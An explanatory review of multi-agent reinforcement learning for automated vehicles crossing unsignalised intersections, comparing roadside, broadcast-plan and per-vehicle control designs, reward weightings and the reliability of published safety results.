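# Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning for autonomous driving at intersections: what the published results show

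## The intersection problem and the terms used to study it

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several decision-makers together, by trial and error, to do well as a group. In road traffic the decision-makers are usually automated vehicles, and one task researchers give them is to cross an intersection without colliding or waiting long. Nearly all of this work is done in simulation. Most of it concerns unsignalised intersections, which have no traffic lights, and connected automated vehicles (CAVs), which drive themselves and exchange data with other vehicles or with roadside equipment.

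### Why crossing paths are hard

On an open road, vehicles travel in the same direction at similar speeds, so driving consists mostly of staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance. At an intersection, the vehicles' paths cross. Dresner and Stone (2008) report in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* that 25% to 45% of vehicle collisions happen at intersections, although intersections make up a very small part of the road. They add that a vehicle at an intersection can end up unable to avoid a collision even if it has been driven correctly.

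The conflict zone is the area where vehicles' paths overlap. In *Cooperative Driving at Unsignalized Intersections Using Tree Search*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) divide it into subzones (36 for a junction with three lanes on each approach) and describe each vehicle's route as the list of subzones it will pass through. Two vehicles conflict if their lists share a subzone. They can cross safely if their uses of that subzone are separated by a gap, which Xu and colleagues set at 1.5 seconds, or 2 seconds for a left turn.

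Geometry therefore determines which vehicles must not overlap in time, but not which of them has right of way. Applying it also requires knowing the vehicles' routes, and often we don't know them. A car thirty metres from the junction may turn, go straight on or stop, and whether it conflicts with another vehicle depends on which it does. Xu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that every vehicle instantly shares its position, speed and intentions with all the others. Human drivers don't share this information, which is one reason why mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven vehicles use the same road, is a harder problem than traffic made up of CAVs alone.

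### Coordination without learning

The oldest way to coordinate traffic at an intersection is a fixed rule, such as a stop sign, a priority road or the duty to yield to the vehicle on the right. Such rules need no communication and work for human drivers, but they don't adapt to the vehicles present. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) describes a cooperative manoeuvre as a temporary departure from these rules. For example, a car on the main road might slow a little so that one from the side road need not stop. Traffic lights are just as rigid. A car that arrives at a random moment at a light with cycle length P, green for a share α of the time, waits on average at least ½(1 − α)²P. For a 20-second cycle that is green half the time, this is 2.5 seconds, even if no other car is on the road.

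In *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004), Dresner and Stone proposed that cars "call ahead" to reserve space at the junction, which they divided into a grid of tiles. An approaching car sends a message with its arrival time, speed, direction, size and acceleration limits. A computer at the junction handles requests on a first-come, first-served basis. It simulates the car's passage and notes which tiles the car would occupy at each time step. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for that moment, the computer rejects the request, and the car slows down and asks again. Otherwise, the computer reserves the tiles for the times the car needs them.

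With one lane in each direction, the average delay in their simulator was 0.016 seconds, against 5.847 seconds for a traffic light with a 20-second cycle. The ratio is about 365 to 1, but traffic was light. Every fiftieth of a second, the simulator had a 0.001 probability of creating a car in each direction, or roughly 180 cars an hour. At that rate most cars find the junction empty, which is when reservations save the most time compared with a light. The cars also could not turn and had to hold a constant speed inside the junction.

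Making cars cross at a constant speed caused the junction to lock up in very heavy traffic. A car that had slowed down took longer to cross and held its tiles for longer, which slowed the next car further. In the 2008 version, Dresner and Stone let cars turn and accelerate inside the junction. They also dealt with a fault in which cars further back in a queue held reservations that kept the car at the front from getting one. Because no car may enter without a confirmation, a lost message can cause a delay but not a crash.

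First come, first served is quick to compute, but it often yields a poor order. Xu and colleagues enumerated every valid crossing order for 20 cars at a junction with a single lane on each approach and found nearly 10 billion. (Cars cannot overtake, so the orders differ only in how the four queues interleave; queues of six, five, five and four cars would give 9.8 billion.) Ranked by total delay, the first-come order was about 4.56 billionth, while the order found by a tree search in a tenth of a second was 648th. In a second experiment, with three lanes on each approach, the difference grew with demand. At 150 vehicles per lane per hour, the average delay was 1.3 seconds for first come, first served and 0.4 seconds for the search; at 300, it was 39.8 seconds and 1.1 seconds. Because a short search beats first come, first served by a wide margin in heavy traffic, a learned method that also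 beats it there may be no better than the search.

Other researchers optimise the vehicles' order and speeds together. Because the order involves whole-number choices and the speeds are continuous, this leads to a mixed-integer program, and solving time becomes the obstacle. Faris, Zanon and Falcone (2024), in *Optimization-based Heuristic for Vehicle Dynamic Coordination in Mixed Traffic Intersections*, call their exact formulation unsuitable for real-time use. They replace it with a heuristic that tests whether swapping two groups of vehicles would help. In simulation, the heuristic ran up to a hundred times faster and came close to the optimum. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) warns that reservation methods may not suit roads with human-driven cars, whose behaviour nobody can control. *Optimization-based Coordination of Traffic Lights and Automated Vehicles at Intersections*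 (2025) finds that optimisation work on junctions without lights has not adequately addressed the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does the heavy computation in advance. It learns a decision rule over hours of simulated driving, so on the road it needs only a quick calculation at each step instead of a search for a good crossing order as the cars approach.

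The basic loop has few parts. An agent, here a car, receives the state, a description of the situation such as the positions and speeds of all vehicles. It takes an action, for instance to brake or accelerate. The simulator moves everything forward by one step and returns a new state and a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. One run from the starting positions to success, collision or timeout is an episode. The rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, is the policy, and training adjusts it to raise the return, the discounted sum of rewards:

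G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 on reaching the far side, decides ten times a second and has γ = 0.99. At the start, that reward is worth 0.61 if the car arrives after five seconds and 0.37 if it arrives after ten, so discounting favors faster crossings without a separate penalty for slowness.

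Many methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate the expected return from a given state. Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, describe the usual way to use it. After each step, the algorithm computes r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the critic's estimate, s the old state and s′ the new one. If the critic valued the old state at 0.6 and the car then braked into a state valued at 0.5, with no reward for that step, the result is about −0.1. Braking turned out worse than expected, so the update makes the policy slightly less likely to brake in that situation.

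*Fine-grained acceleration control for autonomous intersection management using deep reinforcement learning* (Mirzaei and Givargis, 2017) applied this scheme to a small grid of streets. A single agent read the position and speed of every vehicle in the area and set every vehicle's acceleration. It received a reward of 1 when all the vehicles had reached their destinations, and until then a penalty proportional to the remaining distance. Mirzaei and Givargis first tried large penalties for collisions, but these made the agent so cautious that it learned extremely slowly, and collisions still happened. They then built collision avoidance into the simulator, so that a vehicle stopped if it came too close to another. The agent learned to avoid these stops because they delayed the vehicles. The simulator modeled vehicles as points with a safety radius and included no obstacles other than vehicles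 and street boundaries.

This was reinforcement learning with many vehicles but only one decision-maker. Such a design is hard to scale. If each car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, ten cars have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions at every step, and each further car triples the number. The design also needs fast and reliable communication with every vehicle. Later work has often made each vehicle a learner instead. Another reason for the change, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 200 publications and software packages, is that training from the viewpoint of one vehicle tends to produce self-centred and possibly aggressive driving. Donatus and colleagues found the resulting field fragmented, with inconsistent standards of evaluation and differing assumptions about how agents interact and what earns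 a reward, which makes results from different studies hard to compare.

### The formal model

The standard model for a team of agents that each see only part of the scene is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. The definition below follows *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024), and the examples apply it to a junction.

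| Element | Meaning | At a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The decision-makers, numbered 1 to n | The automated cars that approach |
| States | The true situation, with a distribution over starting states | Position, speed and intended route of every vehicle, including hidden ones |
| Actions | What each agent can do; one choice per agent makes a joint action | Go or yield, or a value for acceleration |
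| Transitions | Probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | Vehicle motion, plus the behaviour of any human drivers |
| Reward | One number for the whole team, given the state and the joint action | Progress of all cars, minus a penalty for any collision |
| Observations | What each agent perceives, with probabilities that depend on the actions and the new state | The vehicles within sensor range, with measurement error |
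| Discount or horizon | The weight of later rewards, or the number of steps | A preference for quick crossings, or a time limit |

A solution is a set of policies, one per car, each mapping that car's own history of observations and actions to its next action. The history matters because a single snapshot of positions cannot show that another car has been slowing for the past two seconds. Amato notes that policies based only on the latest observation are popular and can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they do well when that observation contains nearly all the relevant information.

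Finding the best set of policies is computationally hard. For example, if two cars each have two actions, two possible observations (the other car is near, or it is not) and five time steps, each car has 31 possible observation histories. That allows 2³¹ policies per car and 2⁶², or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, pairs of policies. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time in general, even for a small number of agents, and that the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. Problems with one decision-maker who sees the full state can be solved in polynomial time. MARL therefore gives cars at an intersection policies that did well in training, but does not guarantee that they are the best ones.

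### Several learners at once

The simplest way to train many cars is to let each learn alone and treat the others as part of the environment. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, point out that this approach is weak because the other agents keep changing as they learn. Early in training, the other cars at a junction may drive straight through, and a car that yields does well. Once those cars have learned to yield, the same caution causes needless waiting. The same action in the same place now has a different outcome, even though the road and the physics are unchanged. Such an environment is called non-stationary, and estimates based on old experience become outdated.

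Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common response. During training, the critic can use every car's observations and actions because the simulator has all this information. It can therefore attribute a bad outcome to another car's action, whereas a car learning alone would observe the outcome without its cause. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each car drives using only its own observations.

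The advantage of a central critic is smaller than its popularity suggests. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, critics with a central view and critics with a local view are equivalent in theory, and that in practice they often perform alike, though central critics sometimes do worse. A critic that receives only the true state, without the cars' histories, can also produce misleading estimates. For example, a car may inch forward to see past a parked van. If the critic's input already includes the hidden traffic, the manoeuvre adds no information to that input, so the critic's estimate omits the manoeuvre's value to the driver.

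In parameter sharing, a further simplification, all cars use one network. Every car's experience then trains the same policy, and adding a car does not add a network. The cars can still act differently because they observe different things or because each also receives an identifying number.

### Two cars at a conflict zone

A small example combines these difficulties. Cars A and B reach a conflict zone at the same time, and each can go or yield. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first.

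| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| A yields | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If each car learns from its own payoff and starts by trying both actions equally often, going earns −3.5 on average and yielding earns 0.5. Both cars therefore learn to yield, and neither moves. But against a car that always yields, going earns 3 and yielding earns 0, so both learn to go and they crash, after which yielding looks better again. Two learners that update in step can alternate between standoff and collision in this way. Random exploration will often break the pattern and leave one car going and the other yielding, which is stable. In another equilibrium, each car goes with probability 3/14 and neither can gain by changing. The cars then collide in 4.6% of encounters and both stand still in 62%.

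Selfish learning does worse if the reward penalizes waiting too heavily. If the payoffs are changed to −1 for each car in a crash and −2 for yielding to a car that goes, going is the better choice whatever the other car does, and two selfish learners learn to collide every time.

Suppose both cars now receive the same reward, the sum of their two payoffs. In the altered game, each car then gets −2 for a crash and 1 for an orderly crossing. A car does better to yield when the other is going through, so the collision is no longer a stable outcome. In the original game, the shared reward is −20 for a crash, 4 for an orderly crossing and 0 for a standoff, and the cars no longer compete over which gets 3 and which gets 1.

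The agents must still choose between two equally good solutions, A first or B first. A game with one common reward is a potential game, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that potential games always have a stable outcome in which no player randomises. Here there are two such outcomes, and the reward does not favour either. Amato describes the same problem for agents that learn separate value estimates. Even when every agent's estimates are correct, the agents may choose actions that belong to different solutions.

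Parameter sharing can make this worse. If both cars run the same network and their views of the junction are mirror images, each goes with the same probability p. The expected team reward for a single decision is 8p − 28p², which peaks at 0.57, out of a possible 4, when p = 1/7. Even this policy collides in 2% of encounters and leaves both cars waiting in 73%. More training cannot improve on it because the symmetry sets the limit. Something other than the reward has to break the tie, such as a small difference in arrival time, an identifying number, a rule like yielding to the right, or a roadside controller that assigns the order.

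## Choosing who decides: a roadside controller, a broadcast plan or each vehicle

Two cars with mirror-image views of a junction need a way to break the tie, and the options depend on which computer makes the driving decisions. A single roadside computer can drive every car and choose the order in which they cross. Alternatively, it can send all the cars a common plan and let each one control its own accelerator and brakes. Without a roadside computer, each car has to decide from its own sensors whether to go.

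The usual terms, centralised and decentralised, are coarser than this three-way division. *COOR-PLT* (2022), a study of vehicle platoons at junctions without lights, calls control centralised if one controller makes at least one decision for all the CAVs, using information about all of them. Control is decentralised if each vehicle relies on information from within its own detection and communication range. Neither term describes how the policies are trained. Researchers can give each car its own policy, as in centralised training with decentralised execution, and still run all those policies on one roadside computer.

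### Control from the roadside

A central controller has information about every vehicle, but it also has to compute every vehicle's motion in time. *Centralized Cooperation for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (2019) used reinforcement learning to speed up this computation. The learned controller needed 1/400 of the computing time of model predictive control, which solves a new optimisation problem at every step.

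*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system of this kind. A roadside unit with a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, builds a bird's-eye view of the junction. The simulation takes this view as given, so it does not test the lidar processing. The unit uses the view to assemble a separate observation vector for each car it controls. The vector contains the car's speed, position, heading, intended turn and distance from the centre of the junction, and whether the car has entered the junction. It also includes information about nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and an identifier for the training scenario. Each car's policy therefore works from a partial and possibly noisy extract, even though the roadside computer has the whole scene.

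The intended turn also determines which policy drives the car. Yu and colleagues trained separate networks for turning left, going straight and turning right, and they started from recordings of real traffic. The inD dataset contains trajectories that drones recorded at German intersections. It shows where the cars went but not what their drivers did with the pedals and the wheel, so the researchers inferred the actions from changes in speed and heading. A car that slows from 10 to 9 m/s within a second, for instance, must have braked at 1 m/s². Each policy π then learned by minimising a loss of this form:

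−min(Q₁, Q₂) + λ‖π(o) − a‖²

Q₁ and Q₂ are two estimates of the return if the car takes the policy's action after observation o. Using the lower one guards against overestimating the return. The second term penalises departures from the recorded action a, and λ sets how much this imitation counts. When training Q₁ and Q₂ themselves, the researchers added a penalty that lowers the value of actions missing from the recordings. Without this penalty, a policy could come to prefer a manoeuvre that looks good only because no recorded driver tried it. The trained policies scored about 12% above the average behaviour in the data on the reward for this stage.

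The second stage used the CARLA 3D driving simulator and MAPPO, a training algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy. The turn-specific policies shared one critic. The researchers also added self-attention, which compares the parts of a network's input in pairs and weights them according to the situation. A car about to cross the vehicle's path can then get far more weight than one driving away.

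*Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same system, reports training times. The full method reached stable performance after about 250 episodes. It needed more than 800 without the recordings, and about 500 without attention and turn-specific policies. The researchers removed attention and turn-specific policies together, so we don't know how much each contributed.

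In use, the roadside unit computes throttle, brake and steering commands for each car and sends them by radio for the car to carry out. The main test used one junction on CARLA's Town03 map with five vehicles and up to three scripted pedestrians. The system drove one, two or three of the vehicles, and CARLA's traffic software drove the rest. For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran Autoware, an open-source, rule-based driving system, in one of the five vehicles.

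| Controller and map | Vehicles it drove | Failure rate (share of episodes) | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside, Town03 | 1 | 0.01% | 5.52 s |
| Roadside, Town03 | 2 | 0.03% | 5.49 s |
| Roadside, Town03 | 3 | 0.02% | 5.25 s |
| Autoware, Town03 | 1 | 5.31% | 5.77 s |
| Roadside, campus map | 3 | 0.02% | 5.15 s |

The evaluation ran for 10,000 episodes. If that number applies to each row of the table, the roadside controller failed one, three and two times on Town03 in its three settings, and Autoware failed 531 times. The controller's failures are too few to rank its settings.

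A failure means a collision or a timeout, and the papers don't give separate counts. This matters most for Autoware, because a cautious system that waits too long for a gap counts the same as one that hits another car. The comparison also doesn't measure cooperation, because Autoware drove a single vehicle. The roadside controller's failure rate was already down to 0.01% with one vehicle, when no cooperation was possible. A test of cooperation would put three cars with independent controllers into the same episodes.

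Yu and colleagues attribute the shorter travel times with two and three vehicles in the system to coordination. But the total stayed at five, so each car they added to the system replaced one driven by CARLA's traffic software, and having fewer of those cars in the way could also shorten the times. The campus figure is not comparable with the others because that junction is shorter to cross.

Computing time also limits how many cars one unit can drive. The September paper reports average times of 23.7, 31.4 and 38.2 milliseconds for one, two and three cars, with new commands due every 100 milliseconds. Each extra car adds about 7 milliseconds, a less than proportional increase that Yu and colleagues call sub-linear scaling. If that continued, about a dozen cars would use up the whole interval, leaving no time for radio transmission.

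The rest of the control loop also takes time. In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the delays on a campus with one real car and one virtual one. Perception took 28.8 milliseconds, one-way transmission 8.5, the decision about 42 and the car's physical response about 100. The total was about 179 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 1.5 metres. Their simulations used a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, which covers transmission and the decision but leaves out the 129 milliseconds for perception and the car's response.

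In this version, the roadside unit takes over within 25 metres, once the radio link is established. Until then, onboard Autoware software drives the car. The car therefore still needs its own complete driving system, which weakens the argument that roadside control reduces computing in the vehicle. A car inside the junction depends on the link for its steering.

### A plan broadcast to every car

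A roadside computer can coordinate cars without controlling them directly. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) presents one such system, MAPS. A central network, the master, receives vehicles' positions and velocities and broadcasts four numbers between −1 and 1 to all the cars it coordinates. Each car runs a small network, the worker, whose only inputs are those four numbers and the car's own position and velocity. Once a second, the worker raises or lowers the car's target speed by 5 m/s, with no option to keep it unchanged.

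All workers receive the same message and share the same network, yet they can act differently because their positions differ. Training might give one of the four numbers a meaning like "north–south goes first". A car from the north would then speed up and a car from the east would slow down, breaking the tie. Lifshits and colleagues did not prescribe any such meanings. When they plotted the vectors in two dimensions, those from moments when two vehicles were less than 5 metres apart fell in different regions from those from safer moments, so the plan contains information about danger.

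A worker receives a reward of 50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for every other step. The master's reward is the lowest reward among the workers still on their way. Suppose two cars have just crossed and a third is waiting. The average of their rewards is 31.7, but the lowest is −5, so the master isn't rewarded for rushing two cars through while the third waits. When the researchers used the average instead, the success rate in evaluation was 80%.

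The master and workers both keep changing as they learn, so Lifshits and colleagues trained them together for 300 episodes, then the workers alone for 300, then the master alone for 300. They also increased the number of learning cars in stages, from one to three.

The researchers tested MAPS in HighwayEnv, a simulator with simplified vehicle motion. They designed 18 scenarios by hand and rotated each by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees to get 72 configurations. Five vehicles started up to 75 metres from the junction at 20 m/s. MAPS drove three of them, and the other two held their speed whatever happened. The researchers compared MAPS with VN-MADDPG, which varies the exploration noise during training, and QMIXwD, which combines the cars' value estimates into one for the team and also learns from demonstrations.

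| Method | Collisions in 900 training episodes | Collisions in 100 test episodes | Average steps to cross in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | 21 | 0 | 7.8 |
| VN-MADDPG | 132 | 35 | 12.7 |
| QMIXwD | 147 | 31 | 13.2 |

The gap is large but hard to interpret, because the policies were deterministic and the 100 test episodes came from the same 72 configurations as the training episodes. If the starting positions in each configuration are fixed, as the description suggests, 100 random draws contain only about 54 different situations, and the rest are exact repeats. In that case, zero collisions shows that MAPS learned these situations, but it is weaker evidence of how MAPS would handle new ones.

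The staged training may also account for part of the gap. In a separate experiment comparing plan lengths, Lifshits and colleagues trained in a single phase, and a plan of four numbers gave a success rate of 80%, against 70% for two, 78% for eight and 72% for sixteen. The rivals' 65% and 69% are much closer to 80% than to 100%, and the paper does not mention staged training for them. It is also unclear what the rivals could observe, which matters because cars that knew only their own motion and had no plan could hardly avoid each other. Lifshits and colleagues write that all methods received identical observations, but within MAPS the master and the workers receive different ones.

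Lifshits and colleagues tested whether the workers use the master's plan by keeping the workers fixed and replacing the plan, over 400 episodes. The average reward was 56.6 with the real plan, 25.7 with random numbers and −304.7 with zeros. Random numbers are the better comparison, because zeros at every step may be an input that the workers never received in training, although the paper stresses the 361-point difference between the real plan and zeros. Random numbers contain no information about the traffic, yet they lowered the average reward by only 31 points. Since each worker in a collision loses 300 points, that is roughly one more worker in a collision every ten episodes. The workers apparently owe much of their success to learned behaviour tied to their own position, which would work well in a fixed set of scenarios. The result with zeros also means that a car using a real radio link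 should not fill in zeros when a broadcast fails to arrive.

After training with three cars, MAPS also controlled five without further training and succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes; the other six ended in collisions. If these episodes used the same five-vehicle scenarios, the two extra controlled cars replaced the constant-speed ones, so the junction was no busier than before. MAPS can control at most five cars because the master's input has five slots.

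All the results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs. The control is also coarse. At 20 m/s a car travels 20 metres between decisions, so even one that starts 75 metres away makes only about four decisions before it reaches the junction.

### Each vehicle on its own

Cederle, Fabris and Susto (2024), in *A Distributed Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to the cost of a server at every junction and to the constant exchange of data with it. In their design the cars send nothing. Each car uses a network that receives the last three colour images of its surroundings from above, each 48 by 48 pixels, and chooses between two speeds, 0 and 15 m/s. The researchers found that adding more speeds made the system more complex without improving it.

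As in the roadside system, left, straight and right each have a separate network. Every car stores all three and picks one at the start of its trip. Each network learns by deep Q-learning to estimate the return from each of the two speeds, and the car takes the speed with the higher estimate. During training, the car earns 1 point for every metre it travels and 10 for finishing. It loses 1 for each step at a standstill and 10 for a collision.

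The networks trained for a million 0.1-second steps, about 28 hours of simulated driving, at a junction with one lane per approach. Each episode began with four cars, one from each road, making random turns, for 81 possible combinations. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers tested the networks on all the combinations, then trained more often on those with the lowest returns. The simulations used SMARTS, a multi-agent driving research platform that runs on top of the traffic simulator SUMO.

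Cederle and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds and tested the ten resulting models at 600 vehicles an hour. On average, the cars had shorter travel and waiting times than under any of five traffic-light settings. The average collision rate, which appears only in a chart, was low but not zero. Two of the ten models had no collisions, and Cederle and colleagues suggest deploying one of them. But if ten models each have a small chance of colliding, one or two may avoid collisions in a single test by luck, so those two would need to be tested again. Cederle and colleagues also propose adding rule-based checks to prevent the remaining collisions, but they did not try this.

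Ties between identical cars are a particular problem here because a car's image looks the same whichever road it comes from. Suppose four cars, one from each road, are all going straight and arrive at the same distance and speed. There is no randomness after training, so they all drive into the junction together or all wait. Such exact ties will be rare, but the design does not rule them out. The roadside system and MAPS both avoid the problem by including the car's position on the map in the network's input.

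The images are another weak point, because cameras on a car cannot see behind a building or a truck. Cederle and colleagues argue that surround-view cameras already on the market can supply the images, but they describe no such blind spots in their simulated ones. A roadside sensor with a good vantage point has fewer blind spots, which is one of the main reasons Yu and colleagues give for using one.

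Driving without communication does not require learning. *Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections* (Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani, 2025) presents an algorithm that uses only onboard sensors and treats preventing deadlock as a separate problem. Where vehicles do learn, they may still benefit from shared information during training. *SMARTS* (2020) compared seven learning methods, and MADDPG, which trains with central critics, did best in most tasks, especially at the intersection. The platform's developers thought methods in which each car learns independently could be at a disadvantage. This is weak evidence because they averaged over only ten episodes.

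### Cars that announce what they will do

A car can also decide for itself and tell the others. *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in SUMO with 90 vehicles per episode, half of them CAVs and half human-driven. Only the first car in each lane decides. Its policy chooses Stop or Go, and the car broadcasts the choice with a time stamp. Each car then ranks the competing Go requests. Waiting time counts for 40% of the ranking, the number of vehicles on the approach for 30%, demand compared with conflicting approaches for 20% and closeness to the stop line for 10%. A car whose path conflicts with a higher-ranked request changes its own Go to Stop.

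This provides a tie-breaker, which the image-based design lacks. But each car computes the ranking from its own data, so two cars with different data can still produce different orders.

Over 45 test episodes, 0.10% of vehicles had a collision and 97.53% got across in time. When cars did not exchange intentions, collisions rose to 1.22% and only 90.77% got across in time. But the results hardly changed when Fan and colleagues dropped up to half of these messages at random. Both findings can hold because cars send a new message every tenth of a second and the receiver keeps the last one it got. If losses are independent, the chance of missing ten in a row at 50% loss is 1 in 1,024, so random losses leave the receiver with slightly old information. Losing the link for several seconds is a different fault. The closest test of it is the run without intentions, although cars in that run still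 shared their positions and speeds.

Messages do not help with drivers who send none. In the hardest test, 70% of the human drivers were aggressive, and every 12 to 22 seconds a human-driven vehicle made a sudden manoeuvre such as an emergency stop or a forced lane change. In this test, 8.42% of vehicles collided, compared with 0.10% at similarly high demand without these changes.

### Comparing the designs

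| Design | What each decision uses | What the radio transmits | If the messages stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside control (Yu and colleagues) | An extract from the roadside view | Throttle, brake and steering for each car, ten times a second | The car has no driver unless an onboard system takes over |
| Broadcast plan (Lifshits and colleagues) | The car's own motion and four shared numbers | Four numbers for all cars together, once a second | The car knows nothing about other vehicles |
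| Announced intentions (Fan and colleagues) | Each car's own record of the traffic | Positions and speeds, plus Stop or Go from the first car in each lane | The car falls back on its latest records, which go out of date |
| Each vehicle alone (Cederle and colleagues) | Images of the car's surroundings | Nothing | No effect |

Lifshits and colleagues emphasise that their broadcast message stays the same size however many cars there are, but the master also needs to know where the cars are. Either the cars report their positions, which takes more messages as traffic grows, or a roadside sensor detects them, as in the system of Yu and colleagues. Although the workers in MAPS count as decentralised, they depend on the radio more than the cars in SIGN-MAPPO do, because they have no other source of information about the traffic.

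The published failure rates cannot show which allocation is safest, because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues report that 0.02% of episodes failed under the roadside controller, with five vehicles in each episode. Fan and colleagues report a rate for SIGN-MAPPO that is five times as high, 0.10%, but it is a percentage of vehicles. Their 45 episodes contained 4,050 vehicles, so 0.10% is about four vehicles, or perhaps two collisions. If these happened in separate episodes, about 4% of episodes had a collision, which is roughly 200 times the roadside controller's rate. Much of that difference reflects how many more vehicles each of Fan and colleagues' episodes contained.

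A fairer test changes who decides and keeps everything else the same. Yan, König and Burgard (2024), in *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving*, came close to this at two junctions, a motorway on-ramp and a lane drop. They compared two versions with the same critic. In one, each automated car's policy used information only about vehicles within its sensing range. In the other, which they call centralised, it used information about all vehicles. They found that centralised control was not always superior, possibly because a policy with more input must learn to ignore more irrelevant detail. However, their simulator prevented collisions by itself, so the comparison covers traffic flow but doesn't show which version would be safer.

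## Training vehicles to cooperate: rewards, credit and interaction

In reinforcement learning, the reward sets the aim for whichever computer controls a car, including how long the car should wait to avoid a small chance of a crash. When several cars learn at one junction, researchers also have to decide how much each car's reward should depend on the others, and how to tell which car caused a good or bad outcome.

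### What the reward counts

Most rewards for junctions combine points for reaching the far side, a penalty for a collision, and either points for progress or a penalty for delay. The weights differ widely. The table compares the weights in *D-HAL* by Li, Wu and He (2023), *Cooperative Decision-Making for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections* by Liu, Hang and colleagues (2024) and *COIN* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). The D-HAL column shows the reward for the reinforcement-learning methods that Li and colleagues compared with their own.

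| Term | D-HAL's baselines | MA-GA-DDPG (Liu's method) | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | +100 | +5 | +10 |
| Collision | −100 | −10 | −5, and the same for leaving the road |
| Speed or delay | −0.2 per step, or −1 while a conflict is predicted | A bonus that grows with speed, within limits | +1 per metre, plus a small bonus for speed |
| Comfort | None | None | None |
| Team outcome | None | None | The average reward of all vehicles |

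These weights imply an exchange rate between delay and collisions. Suppose a car can go now, with probability p of colliding, or wait k steps and then cross safely. Let B be the points for arriving, C the collision penalty and c the charge for each step of waiting. Ignoring discounting, going now earns (1 − p)B − pC on average, and waiting earns B − kc. The two are equal when

p = kc / (B + C)

The cars in D-HAL act every 0.2 seconds, so a five-second wait takes 25 steps. The baselines' reward deducts 0.2 points a step, so a car trained on it does better to go than to wait five seconds whenever the chance of a collision is below 2.5%. With a deduction of 1 point a step, the threshold is 12.5%. Li and colleagues chose the larger deduction so that cars would prepare early for a conflict, but it also makes the penalty for waiting for another car five times as large. Raising the collision penalty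 to 1,000 would lower the 12.5% threshold to 2.3%, but very large penalties made Mirzaei and Givargis's agent so cautious that it hardly learned.

Two general-purpose algorithms trained on this reward, TD3 and SAC, got cars across in about 8 seconds, but only about 89% of cars passed at low demand and 72% to 74% at high demand. DCL-AIM, a learning method designed for intersections, was trained on the same reward and got every car across, in 12.5 seconds at low demand and 27 seconds at high demand. It adds a separate mode for coordination and a mechanism to prevent collisions, so the reward alone does not explain how the cars drove.

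Li and colleagues argue that discounted rewards suit this problem poorly. Each possible conflict makes some range of accelerations bad, which cuts a notch into the graph of reward against acceleration, and the notches move whenever other cars change their behaviour. D-HAL therefore replaces reinforcement learning with discriminators, networks that learn to classify outcomes. Some of them predict whether an action will put the car in conflict with another and which of the two has priority. Another predicts whether the approach will end in a collision. The policy then learns by minimising a loss of the form

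β × (speed term) + (1 − β) × (safety term)

The speed term favours acceleration when there is no conflict. In a conflict, the safety term favours acceleration by the car with priority and braking by the other. The weight β is proportional to the distance from the stop line, so a starting value of 0.2 at 100 metres falls to 0.1 at 50 metres, and safety counts for more as the car gets closer. Identical cars cannot break ties by themselves, so rules decide which has priority. Priority goes to the car already due to arrive first. If that doesn't settle it, the car on the right goes first, or the one going straight on if the two face each other.

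D-HAL got every car across the junction, in 9.1 seconds at low demand and 15.3 seconds at high demand. It also blocks actions that would create new predicted conflicts, and holds a car outside the junction until its path is clear. Li and colleagues did not test the method without these rules, so we don't know how much of its success comes from the learning.

In COIN, successful cars took about 510 steps on average at the intersection. With a discount factor of 0.99, the arrival bonus of 10 is worth only 0.06 at the start of such a trip, so the points for each metre travelled provide most of the incentive early on. A crash ends the trip and forfeits the points for the remaining metres, so a crash far from the destination lowers the car's return by much more than the stated 5-point penalty.

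Other researchers reward the group's outcome directly. The roadside system of Yu and colleagues gives a completion bonus only when every controlled car has reached its destination. The reward also includes the cars' total progress, a penalty for a short time to collision (the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed), and terms for collisions and smooth driving. The researchers set the weights by trial over repeated training runs, giving priority to safety.

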